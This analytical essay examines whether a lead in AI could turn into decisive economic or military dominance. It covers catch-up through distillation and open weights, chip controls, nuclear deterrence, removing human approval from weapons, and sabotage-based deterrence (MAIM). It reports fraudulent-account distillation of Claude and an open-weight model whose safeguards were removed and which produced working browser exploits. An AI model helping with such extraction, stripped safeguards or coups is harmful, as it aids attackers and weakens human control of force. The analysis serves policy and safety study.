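But much of the money does not come from current income. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which draws on the Financial Times, reports that Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more in the third quarter than their businesses brought in. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly seven times its cash and short-term investments. In the model, a follower falls behind because its lower income buys fewer chips. If investors pay for chips in the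 hope of future profits, a promising follower can raise money too, and the leader may have to stop building when investors lose confidence.

Extra hardware may also improve technology less than the flywheel case requires. *Decisive Economic Advantage* has no direct evidence on β, the strength of this effect. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China, and had attracted almost 12 times as much private AI investment in 2024, without gaining a durable lead in capability. If the United States used all of that capacity, the ratio of American to Chinese technology would rise almost eightfold in a year with a β of 0.9, or about 1.6-fold with a β of 0.2, before any diffusion. The lack of a durable American lead fits a low β much better, although Sytsma's model concerns economies that already run on AGI, where β could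 be higher than it is now.

### Labour, accidents and catching up

The model assumes that AI can replace people in every kind of work. If some tasks still needed people, an economy could not keep growing just by running more AI. Sytsma addresses this in an appendix with a version in which AI is an imperfect substitute. In that version, a deployment gap can matter less or more than under perfect substitution, depending on how much work AI already does. For example, if the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily AI can replace people, is 2 and AI supplies 100 times as much labour as people do, making the AI workforce 10% larger adds 9.1% to an economy's effective labour, compared with 9.9% under perfect substitution. If AI supplies only a tenth as much labour as people, the same increase adds 2.4% instead of 0.9%.

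This reply covers only elasticities above 1. Below 1, people become a bottleneck that no amount of AI can remove. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5, and AI supplies ten times as much labour as people do in the follower's economy and 1,000 times as much in the leader's. The leader's hundredfold lead in deployment then gives it only 10% more effective labour, though its better technology could still make it richer. Sytsma could answer that AGI can by definition do everything people do. The disagreement is then about whether AI will reach that point throughout the economy, including in jobs that the law or customers reserve for people.

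Leaving out accidents is a more serious omission for a race in which developers gain speed by cutting safety. Sytsma assumes that AI systems work reliably and stay under control, so a leader that skipped its safety checks would gain speed without suffering any accidents. Sytsma acknowledges that the results hold only if developers solve the problems of reliability and control. Jackson (2026), also at RAND, argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that what matters is the benefit of AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. An economy that adopts AI later but manages it better could then overtake the early leader. For instance, a leader with 1.3 times the follower's income would lose its whole advantage if accidents destroyed 23% of its income and none of the follower's. Jackson's scenarios are hypothetical, and accidents could also spread through shared infrastructure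 and supply chains, harming even a careful follower.

The model also leaves out trade and alliances. If the follower buys the leader's AI products, it might benefit from them or might neglect its own industry. Sytsma accepts that trade could either widen or narrow the gaps.

The equations are linear and their coefficients never change, so a gap that starts to widen never stops. Sytsma defends this as a first approximation, but concedes in a footnote that if followers caught up more effectively when they were further behind, fewer gaps would start to widen, and those that did would level off at a very large but finite size.

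Sytsma may also have set too low a limit on how fast a follower can catch up. The most negative value of λx, −0.30, halves a technology gap in 2.3 years. In Gan's (2026) model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the spread of the leader's methods closes 10.6% of the capability gap each month, which would halve it in about six and a half months. This spread supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start. However, Gan chose the rate to fit an assumed lag of six months rather than measuring it, and the two models use different scales for capability.

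The comparison still shows how much the outcome depends on diffusion. Gan's rate corresponds to a λx of about −1.28 a year. If this replaced −0.2 in Sytsma's flywheel case, the gaps would still widen while hardware was plentiful, because 0.81 is greater than 0.26. But once deployment outgrew the hardware, the gaps would start to close, because 0.09 is less than 0.13.

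## How followers catch up

Neither Sytsma nor Gan measured how fast a leader's methods reach its rivals. The speed depends on how rivals learn the methods and what work they must still do themselves afterward.

### What a follower can copy

The easiest thing to copy is the knowledge that an approach works. Once one developer has succeeded with it, rivals can invest in it even if it might have seemed hopeless before. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), several developers built their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing its first, o1, and some used several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

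These followers knew which approach to pursue, but they still had to work out how to do it. Even a developer that fully understood a rival's new model on its release day might need three months to train its own, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. B can copy Developer A's dropped review without working out a method. It only has to learn that A dropped the review and decide to do the same. Followers can therefore copy an advantage gained by cutting safety faster than one gained by better algorithms.

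Published research gives a follower methods that others have already tested. But the leader reads the same papers, and if a new method helps both sides equally, a tenfold difference in compute remains tenfold. A follower must also find out which methods work in its own models. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that they cannot rely on published results alone.

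A researcher who changes companies can bring unpublished knowledge, including which ideas failed. The heads of Moonshot AI and of Tencent's AI research returned to China from the United States. Such moves are less common than the famous cases suggest. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that of every 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Chinese developers pay roughly an eighth of what leading American ones do, and a chip shortage gives their researchers less freedom to try new ideas.

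A follower can also put many questions to a stronger model and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, and said that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

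Anthropic wants stricter controls on chips and has an interest in blaming distillation for its rivals' progress. It attributed only about 150,000 exchanges, or 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, so Claude probably contributed little to DeepSeek's models. But three American security agencies, including the FBI, also said in September 2026 that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

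Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a developer reach a stronger model's broad abilities with several times less compute. It works less well when the new model is much smaller than the one it learns from. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. After training on R1's answers, a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distillation mainly helps a developer catch up rather than overtake. The follower still needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning to build strong reasoning, and it cannot query a model that the leader keeps private.

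If a developer publishes its model's weights, meaning the values of all those parameters, a follower gets the finished model without training anything. It can run the model on its own computers and adapt it. It usually does not get the training data, the code or the method, as *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* explains, so it cannot easily build a successor. Running the model may also be hard because of the hardware required. Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and the non-profit Mozilla lists 64 or more AI chips for serving it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

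Spies and hackers could steal what a leader will not publish, such as the weights of an unreleased model or the code that trained it. A thief would have one excellent model, but would still need chips to run it and staff to improve it. Reverse engineering is similarly limited, because anyone who buys a robot or a chip can take it apart and study the design, but may not learn how to manufacture it. Chipmakers have machines from the Dutch company ASML in their own factories, yet Davidson, in the essay for Forethought, thinks the United States would have to rediscover much of ASML's progress if it lost access to the company.

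### How many months behind

The usual measure of a follower's lag is the time since a leading model first reached the follower's current score. Raschka (2026) used this measure in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, with scores from an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no open-weight model had done better, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

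Followers look strongest when they are measured on the day they release a model. Kimi K3 was third in the world in an Artificial Analysis ranking in July 2026, but The Korea Times reported in September that it had fallen to ninth as American companies released newer models.

Lags also differ between skills. The table combines Raschka's figure with several from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Mozilla's estimate as reported by Tom's Hardware, and a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

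| Comparison | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, general capability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Open and closed models, general capability (Epoch AI) | January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open and closed models, length of tasks (Tom's Hardware) | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Open and closed models, cyberattack ability (Semafor) | August 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Open and closed models, cyberattack ability (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
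| Open and closed models, furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | 7 months |
| Open and closed models, general capability (Raschka) | December 2026 | 3 months |
| Chinese and American models, general capability (Epoch AI) | Since 2023 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |

Several of these figures probably understate the real lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 4–6 months behind on public tests but 8–10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers may tune their models to the public tests or accidentally train on the questions. In July 2026, the month Kimi K3 reached third place, it scored 32.2% on a British and American test of hacking ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

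Leaders also have models that outsiders cannot test. Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June 2026, so a rival that matched it three months after its release would have been seven months behind.

### From DeepSeek-R1 to Qwen4-Max

The gap has closed and reopened before. In December 2024, DeepSeek V3 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o, with 94.1 points against 95.5 on a composite score by the research firm SemiAnalysis. DeepSeek released R1 the next month, only four months after OpenAI announced o1. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* recounts that the share price of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, fell almost 20% a few days later. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports Mozilla's estimate that the average gap between open and closed models fell from 8 percentage points in January 2024 to almost nothing in February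 2025. By mid-2026 it had widened again to 3.3 points.

On Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind at its release, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max followed in November 2026. On Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, it came ninth for building websites and other user interfaces and 18th for work as an agent (IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026)). American models took the first eight places for user interfaces and all of the top ten in the overall ranking. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 29th overall, below the older Kimi K3, although the difference was within the margin of error. The votes measure what people like, so they are weaker evidence about capability than the indices.

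Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders for almost two years without overtaking them. This fits equally poorly with a runaway lead and with the idea that followers are about to catch up.

### Why a steady lag can hide a growing gap

As with A and B, the same lag in months can mean a small or a large gap in capability. In June 2026, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an Artificial Analysis index, matching the score OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had achieved 3.4 months earlier. But *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) points out that Claude Fable 5 already scored 60. A single strong release had opened a large gap in capability while the lag was still short.

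Faster progress has the same effect. According to Mozilla, the length of the tasks that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. An open model that matches the closed models of 4.4 months ago can therefore complete tasks 57% as long as today's closed models can. If progress were twice as fast and the lag stayed at 4.4 months, the figure would drop to 33%.

Mozilla also estimates that open models are improving faster than closed ones, with a doubling every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in roughly a year. But Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose slightly, from three months to four, so relying on that projection would be rash.

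The same distinction is missing from Kokotajlo's 2019 argument that a developer could become dominant during gradual progress by keeping its discoveries secret. Kokotajlo's later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time.

If the leader has 100 secret ideas and its rival finds 100 ideas a year, the leader is a year ahead. If everyone then works ten times as fast, the rival finds 100 ideas in five weeks, and the lead shrinks to five weeks unless the leader has built up a much larger stock of secrets. Kokotajlo compares the developers to two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they remain three seconds apart. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, that research is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance then grows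 only slightly, and the lead in time shrinks greatly.

The correction does not rule out dominance, because five weeks at the new speed brings as much progress as a year at the old one. The leader keeps its relative advantage, but to enlarge it, the leader must keep making discoveries that others lack. Kokotajlo still thinks a company with 30% of the world's strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. He arrived at the 30% figure by judgement rather than calculation.

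### Could a country stop others from catching up?

Davidson's argument that one country could outgrow the world depends on the leader's economy growing by itself. The Forethought essay considers four objections to this.

Followers can catch up by trading with each other. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If growth speeds up with size, the countries producing the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it, so a leader needs more than half of world output to pull away. Davidson replies that AI could take the United States past that point. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable rise would give the United States about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

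Trade would still be a problem for the leader. If two sides split the gains from a deal equally, the smaller one grows by a larger percentage, so a leader with 70% of world output would see its share fall. Davidson responds that a country this strong could refuse any deal that didn't keep it ahead.

No country is self-sufficient, however. Advanced chips need equipment and skills from several countries, and a leader that suddenly stopped trading would have to recreate what it used to buy. Davidson thinks it might stop trading anyway. If the break cut every country's output to a third, the leader would keep its share of world output, and an economy that doubled every year would recover in less than two years. The leader could also reduce trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get better terms. Davidson's argument assumes that a break would hurt every country about equally. A leader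 that lost its only supplier of chipmaking machines might suffer far more than the supplier's other customers.

Davidson thinks the most convincing objection is that technology spreads. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, and AI would be most valuable combined with them. American companies would compete to sell their AI to German manufacturers, for example, who would use it to build advanced robots in Germany. The US government could forbid these sales, but American companies would then lose revenue and perhaps lose customers to Chinese rivals. Davidson concludes that a country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. A group of allies that wants to exclude authoritarian countries is most likely to attempt this, but a small group that has seized power in a coup might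 also do so.

The last objection is that each partner might refuse to begin for fear of being outgrown later. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson doubts that this concern would stop a single country, whose government can prevent part of it from breaking away, or an alliance that shares an ideology.

### Would automated research leak less?

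Kokotajlo disagreed that a leader would need such a large effort, because people leak, spy and take products apart at human speed. If AI made the leader's research 100 times as fast, engineers who spent six months copying one of its products would end up with something 50 years out of date, measured at the old pace of research. Automation would also take people out of the research, so no employee would know the important secrets, and a foreign government could not place a human spy among the AI systems in a data centre.

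Davidson answered that followers would have AI too, and that it should speed up copying a finished product at least as much as inventing one from nothing. Kokotajlo was partly imagining a different situation, in which the leader's AI was far beyond anyone else's. Davidson accepted that if software improved explosively, a follower six months behind might have AI too weak to copy the leader's products in time. But the follower would have equally good AI soon after software reached its limits, and could still catch up if robots and factories took years to build. Kokotajlo expected them to take much less time, so the two disagree largely about how quickly industry can grow.

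Leaks through employees would probably decline, as Kokotajlo predicts. But the distillation of Claude that Anthropic described required only customer accounts. A leader could prevent this by keeping its best models to itself, but it would then lose the revenue that pays for its chips.

### Chip controls

The United States has tried to keep China behind mainly by limiting exports of advanced chips and the machines that make them. The best argument for these limits is that a large shortage of compute is hard to overcome. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI concludes that copying, hiring and distillation together probably cannot make up for a tenfold disadvantage. Qian argues that China's plentiful electricity does not solve the problem either, because Chinese developers lack the advanced chips and memory to use it. Zhipu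 AI's Tang Jie has said that the gap with the United States may be widening.

However, export controls have been in place for years without giving American developers a lead of several years. Chinese companies have smuggled in some chips and rented others through cloud services. Zhipu AI trained GLM-5, a model with 744 billion parameters, entirely on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. This shows that China can train a strong model without American chips, but not that it can keep up that way. GLM-5 scored 146.6 on Epoch AI's index in February 2026, slightly below the 147.3 of OpenAI's o3, released ten months earlier.

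Better algorithms weaken chip controls further. If algorithmic efficiency keeps rising sixfold a year and a follower can use the new methods, it will take about 1.3 years to match a model trained with ten times its compute, without any extra chips. If distillation also cuts the compute it needs to a third, it will take about eight months. That is close to the average Chinese lag of seven months, though the inputs are so rough that the match could be a coincidence.

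The leader can use the new methods too, with ten times the compute. Some algorithms also work better in larger training runs, which favours the leader further. Efficiency gains therefore undermine a policy of keeping a particular capability out of China much more than they undermine a policy of staying ahead. Epoch AI expects the gap to narrow little over the next two or three years, but is less sure about later, when China may make better chips of its own.

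### Secrecy

Laws against sharing technology have failed before. Kokotajlo recalls that England tried to keep its early industrial inventions at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. He thinks a single AI project would leak less than a whole economy. Rivals would also find it harder to pool their AI research than to organise a trade embargo, because AI progress depends on a few talented people who talk face to face.

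AI companies give followers a lot of help when they announce and sell their models. Davidson argues that OpenAI made reasoning models much easier to reproduce just by announcing o1 with a graph showing how its performance improved when it used more compute on each question. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but it found one network of resellers running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

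Followers may be getting less access to open weights, even without government action. Meta has moved from the open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark, and Moonshot attached stricter terms to Kimi K3 than to Kimi K2. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026) reports, citing an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, that developers also now wait longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, increasingly for commercial reasons.

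Slower diffusion would make dominance easier, but it would also give people more time to prepare for dangerous capabilities. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

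## From a technical or economic lead to military dominance

Keeping a large lead in AI would not by itself give a country control over a rival with an army. The country would also need effective weapons or other means of coercion, enough time to use them before the rival copied or countered them, and leaders willing to accept the consequences.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in 2024 that the military advantage from superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents, according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). The political scientist James Fearon argues the opposite in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection of papers. He points out that a brilliant design for a drone swarm is useless until people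 have built the factories, produced the drones and retrained the army, which takes thousands of small decisions by people with conflicting interests.

### Possible routes to dominance

Hacking would be the quickest route to military dominance because it requires no new factories. A leader with much better AI might shut down a rival's communications, radar and command systems at the same time. Fearon accepts that this could greatly help a conventional attack for a while. But the rival would eventually repair its systems, so the leader would have to destroy its weapons or overthrow its government before then. The rival can also disconnect its most important systems from outside networks and send orders using printed tables of random codes. The leader's own weapons depend on software too, and the leader cannot be sure that nobody has hacked them.

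Nuclear weapons are a much bigger obstacle. A country that could be hit by a surprise attack and still destroy some of the attacker's cities is extremely dangerous to invade. To remove that danger, the side with the lead would have to destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons before they were launched and shoot down the rest.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes the best case that a leader could do this, arguing that AI could make military equipment much cheaper. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, a country can overwhelm its enemy's defences for a tenth of what the enemy spends on them. AI could do much of the design work, analysis and paperwork that make military equipment expensive. If interceptors then cost only $100,000, the defender would have the advantage. It could put tens of thousands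 of them in orbit, along with radar satellites that detect the wakes of moving submarines, which underwater drones could then follow. Pimpale thinks AI could make such projects affordable by the mid-2030s.

Pimpale's own figures suggest that this would be harder than it sounds. The essay forecasts a tenfold fall in costs, which would make the interceptor as expensive as the missile, but a $100,000 interceptor requires a hundredfold fall. At the two rocket companies that Pimpale examines, research, development and administration account for roughly half to two thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. The rest of the savings would have to come from production and components. Some components could become much cheaper. For example, a star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000, although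 its parts may cost only a few thousand. But even a tenfold fall in total costs would require savings of this kind in most of the production process.

Fearon's main objection is that thousands of things would have to go right on the first attempt, and nobody could test the whole plan beforehand. Suppose a rival has 100 submarines, silos and mobile launchers, and the leader has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the leader has only a 37% chance of destroying all 100. To raise that to 99%, it would need a 99.99% chance against each target, and it couldn't confirm that it had one without going to war. Missile defences might stop the surviving weapons, but the rival could add decoys or deliver its bombs in other ways. Russia is developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-armed torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

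These countermeasures may come too late, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). The United States formally began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. A threatened country could respond faster by dispersing its launchers or by preparing to fire as soon as its sensors report an attack, although the second option makes accidental war more likely. But the leader would also need years to launch its satellites and interceptors, and its rivals could watch it do so. A surprise attack that completely disarms a major nuclear power therefore looks unlikely, but a leader could make its rivals much less confident in their deterrents.

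A leader might instead mass-produce autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without a person choosing each one. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a view, based on the history of earlier technologies, that military strength depends mainly on large numbers of the most important weapons. Robotics has advanced slowly, so AI may not speed up weapons manufacture soon, and the country with the best AI models may not have the most factories. Drones did help Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine hold back Russia, so a lead in autonomous weapons could decide a limited war, but it would not make a nuclear power safe to invade. Fearon also expects better targeting to help defenders more than attackers, who have to cross open ground.

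Economic pressure has a poor record against nuclear powers. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet the United States has failed to make it give up its nuclear weapons. Fearon compares a war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome can win against a much richer opponent.

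This argument applies best to what a country already has. North Korea's nuclear weapons have protected its government without making the country rich. Similarly, a country that fell far behind in AI might keep its independence while the leader claimed the resources of space, as the Forethought essay imagines. It could stop the leader only by risking nuclear war over resources it had never owned.

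### The security dilemma

A lead in AI can also cause a conflict that neither side wants. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained how steps one state takes for its own safety can threaten others. The others arm themselves in response, and everyone may end up less safe. Jervis thought the danger was greatest when attacking was easier than defending and other states could not tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

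AI does badly on the second test. The same model might protect a computer network or break into one. Vaynman and Volpe write in the RAND collection that AI's civilian and military uses are often functionally identical. The first test is harder to judge. Fearon expects AI to favour defenders on land, but Rendall and colleagues note that other analysts expect it to favour attackers, for instance by helping them invent biological weapons.

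Suppose two hostile states defend themselves with missile batteries. When a battery detects an attack, its computer takes 4 seconds to choose a target, and an officer takes another 10 seconds to approve the shot. If one state removes the approval step, its batteries can destroy the other state's batteries before the officers there approve a shot. The other state cannot know whether the first only wants to protect itself.

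The officer's job is to catch mistakes. Suppose each state's computer mistakes a harmless aircraft for an attacker once a year, and the officer prevents 95% of the resulting shots. A state loses 5 points on some scale for each wrongful shot that is fired. Each year there is also a 1% chance of war, in which a state with slower batteries than its enemy loses an extra 1,000 points. Neither state wants to attack, so being faster than the other brings no benefit. The table shows a state's expected loss per year.

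| | Rival keeps approval | Rival has removed approval |
|---|---|---|
| **State keeps approval** | 0.25 | 10.25 |
| **State removes approval** | 5 | 5 |

Each state should keep human approval if its rival does, and remove it otherwise. A state will remove it if it thinks there is more than a 47.5% chance that its rival has. It cannot easily find out, because a battery looks the same from outside whether or not an officer has to approve each shot.

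The result changes if mistakes can start wars. If each wrongful shot had a 1% chance of starting a war in which the state lost 1,000 points, the state would lose 15 points a year by removing approval and at most 10.75 by keeping it. It should therefore keep its officers even against a faster rival. States can also hide or disperse their batteries so that enough survive the first shots, and then ten seconds matter much less.

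### Speed and human approval in the US military

American military documents from 2026 favor speed, but they do not show that the military has stopped requiring human approval for attacks. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, said in its January strategy for military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy called for deploying the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. It also created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

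In April, the Pentagon approved revised rules for choosing targets without announcing them, and these come much closer to the example of the missile batteries. According to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a person currently initiates each action. The document describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while a person monitors them. It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

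The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The Joint Staff said the revision drew on exercises and wargames, among other sources. Because the document is not public, outsiders cannot check whether those wargames showed that requiring human approval leads to defeat in battle.

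The official's assurance is also hard to interpret because "autonomous weapons" has no agreed definition, as Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Existing policy requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which could mean approving each shot or only approving a mission. In June, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update this policy. According to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), the update might loosen the rules for less dangerous systems while still requiring human approval for lethal ones.

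The Pentagon is also reorganising how it buys autonomous weapons. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare a new command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. The army plans to have autonomous "fires", which include artillery and missiles, by fiscal year 2028, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The military will use competitions, exercises and combat to decide which systems to buy in large numbers, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. If these tests measure speed more carefully than mistakes, they will favour weapons that act without waiting for human approval.

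Some of the new rules remove delays before a weapon enters service rather than before it fires. Under a November memorandum on weapons that shoot down drones, officials must treat slow approvals as an operational risk and finish legal reviews within about ten days. The memorandum leaves the rules for using the weapons unchanged, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. This change is more like developer A's decision to drop its safety review than the removal of an officer. Faster reviews are dangerous if the old ones used to find faults, but not if they mostly repeated earlier work.

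A supplier can be penalized for insisting on human approval. Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon after arguing that AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. A US appeals court has since upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company, according to C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

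All of this evidence comes from the United States, so it cannot show whether China or Russia has kept human approval. Each side in a security dilemma needs to know this about the other. The stakes are highest for nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* points out that there is no agreed definition of the principle that a human must decide on their use, and no means of enforcing it. Rendall and colleagues add that automation might appeal most to weaker nuclear powers that are losing ground, and that the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions.

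### The atomic bomb, HMS Dreadnought and the missile gap

From 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. During those years, the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The United States responded to the blockade with an airlift rather than an atomic attack, partly because it had few bombs, about 9 in 1946 and 13 in 1947. The Soviet army could also have invaded much of Western Europe in reply, and most American leaders did not want another war.

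The atomic monopoly shows that a lead of several years does not bring dominance without large numbers of weapons and the will to use them. It is weaker evidence about AI, because an atomic bomb does not help its owner design a better one, as AI might. A leader in AI could also copy its system onto every suitable computer it owned, although it would still need factories to produce drones or missiles.

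The British battleship HMS Dreadnought, which entered service in 1906, had ten heavy guns when most battleships had four. It made older battleships obsolete, including those in Britain's own fleet, then the largest in the world. Germany could now compete from a nearly level start, and it completed its first similar ships in 1909. Britain still had good reason to go first, because the United States and Japan were already planning ships of this kind. Britain stayed ahead by building more of them, and in August 1914 it had 20 dreadnought battleships to Germany's 13. The race was expensive and made the two countries more hostile to each other.

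A new AI method could similarly make the leader's older models obsolete, but the leader's greater computing power could help it stay ahead. However, rivals could copy the method much faster than navies could build a battleship. Britain also had a good idea of how many ships it needed because navies could count each other's ships, while AI developers and governments have no comparable way to measure their rivals' strength.

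The missile gap of the late 1950s shows that even an imaginary lead can be dangerous. The United States learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union was far behind, but it kept building and eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1962, the Soviet Union secretly placed missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for its inferiority, and the two countries came close to nuclear war.

Governments could overestimate a rival's AI, as the United States overestimated Soviet missiles, and take longer to discover the mistake. Satellite photographs helped settle the argument about missiles, but a photograph of a data centre cannot show what the models inside can do. Governments have also underestimated their rivals, so the missile gap does not show that such fears are usually unfounded. American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb by mid-1953, but the Soviets tested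 one in 1949.

### Why a feared lead can provoke an attack

A state that expects a rival to become unbeatable has a reason to attack before that happens. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no superpower would let a rival turn an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. They expect superpowers to threaten to sabotage such a rival's AI project, and they want to turn these threats into a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

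Under MAIM, states would make clear which kinds of AI development they would disrupt, with fully automated AI research as the main example. A state that objected to a rival's project would begin with limited sabotage and escalate if the rival continued. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that sabotage is feasible because the largest data centres are hard to hide or move underground, and most AI companies have poor security. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation after an attack, MAIM is meant to stop a project before it succeeds, so it could work even if the target never found out who was responsible.

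Critics doubt that states could detect a rival's progress in time to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals cannot observe each other's progress as reliably as MAIM requires. David Abecassis thinks automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time at months to years, and that states could agree on earlier warning signs and ways to verify them.

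A second criticism, by Iskander Rehman and colleagues, is that the threat might not deter anyone. A state that stops its project loses it, just as it would if the project were sabotaged. If a rival has a 70% chance of successfully sabotaging the project, the state has a 30% chance of success if it continues and none if it stops. The threat works only if the state would lose more than the project to sabotage, or would gain something by stopping, such as a halt by the rival. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat could still push a determined state towards less risky methods, and that protecting its data centres would take money and time. This is a reasonable argument that sabotage could slow a race, but it gives weaker support to the claim that sabotage could prevent one.

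Experts also disagree about whether AI projects should remain easy to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that it looks like an escalation. Frelinger and Mueller at RAND want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient (*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, 2026). Better protection for data centres makes a surprise attack less tempting, but it may also encourage a bid for dominance.

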